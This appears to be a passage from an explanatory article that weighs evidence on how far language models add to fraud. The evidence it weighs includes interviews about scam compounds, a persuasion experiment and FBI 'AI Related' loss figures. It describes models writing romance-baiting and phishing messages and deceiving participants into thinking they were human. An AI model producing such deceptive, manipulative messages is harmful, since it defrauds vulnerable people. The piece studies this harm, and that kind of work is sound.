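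Nobody reported a scam that ran without human workers. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. Squire's simulated delivery scams cost only about 1.5 cents per conversation, but a romance-baiting scam would cost more because it lasts for weeks and the model has to process a growing history of messages. Syndicates that hold workers by force also pay them far less than an ordinary wage. Prices have probably changed since the interviews, so cost may already be a smaller obstacle.

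The interviews have two main weaknesses as evidence of harm. Gressel and colleagues found people through aid organisations, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 interviewees are not a random sample. If several came from the same compounds, their accounts could reflect the practice of only a few employers. More importantly, daily use of the models doesn't show that they increased anyone's losses. Romance-baiting was already very profitable when workers wrote every message themselves, and a tool that only saves them typing might not produce any more victims. The week-long experiment, in which the model got 46% compliance and human partners got 18%, suggests that models could do more than save typing, but its participants weren't dealing with a real syndicate or being asked for money.

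### What the loss figures count

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4%.

The FBI applies its "AI Related" label to any complaint that mentions AI, whether the complainant had proof that AI was used, suspected it or mentioned AI for another reason. For example, a complaint about a scheme that promised profits from AI trading software could get the label even if people wrote all the scheme's messages.

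The label also covers much more than text. Criminals clone the voice of a relative in distress or make videos in which a celebrity appears to recommend an investment. The Senate Aging Committee describes an 82-year-old man who lost more than $690,000 after seeing a fake video of Elon Musk. Such losses are part of the harm from AI, but they aren't evidence of how persuasively a language model writes. The FBI doesn't publish separate totals for text, voices and images, so nobody can tell from its figures how much of the $893 million involved text from a model.

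The label must also miss many cases, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. In the week-long experiment, nearly all the participants who had doubts still decided that the model was human. Some victims don't know they are being defrauded at all, so they can't report that a model took part. The FBI runs a programme that looks for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency fraud and warns them. By the end of 2025, it had contacted more than 8,100 people, 77% of whom had not known about the fraud.

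Investment fraud shows how large the gap might be. Complaints that mentioned AI made up $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, or less than 8%. The FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That doesn't follow from the figures alone, which would be the same if AI had played a part in only 8% of the losses. The interviews are better evidence for the FBI's conclusion, at least for frauds run from compounds where workers use ChatGPT every day.

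Many victims never report their losses. The Senate Aging Committee cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024. The committee says $2.4 billion was reported to federal agencies, so the true figure could be up to 34 times as high. However, it also gives an FBI figure of $4.8 billion for the same age group and year. Multiplying the $893 million by 34 would be wrong, because the $81.5 billion is an upper limit for all kinds of fraud, and victims of AI-assisted fraud may be more or less likely to report it than other victims.

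The figures can't show a trend either, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, according to its three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over. Total losses in this age group rose by 59% from 2024 to 2025, which could reflect AI, larger criminal operations, more willingness to report or a mixture of these.

Claims about how many fraudulent messages AI helps to write have a similar limitation. The committee states that criminals now create over 82% of phishing emails with AI's help. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't measure how many people the emails deceive. An email written by a model counts towards the percentage even if it is deleted unread and harms no one.

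Knowing who wrote every message would not be enough to measure how much harm the models had added. Some people who paid after talking to a model would also have paid a human scammer, while others would never have received a message in their own language without the model. To estimate the added harm, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without models. Seized records from a syndicate that introduced the tools in some teams before others might allow this comparison, as the staggered launch of Change.org's writing tool did for petitions.
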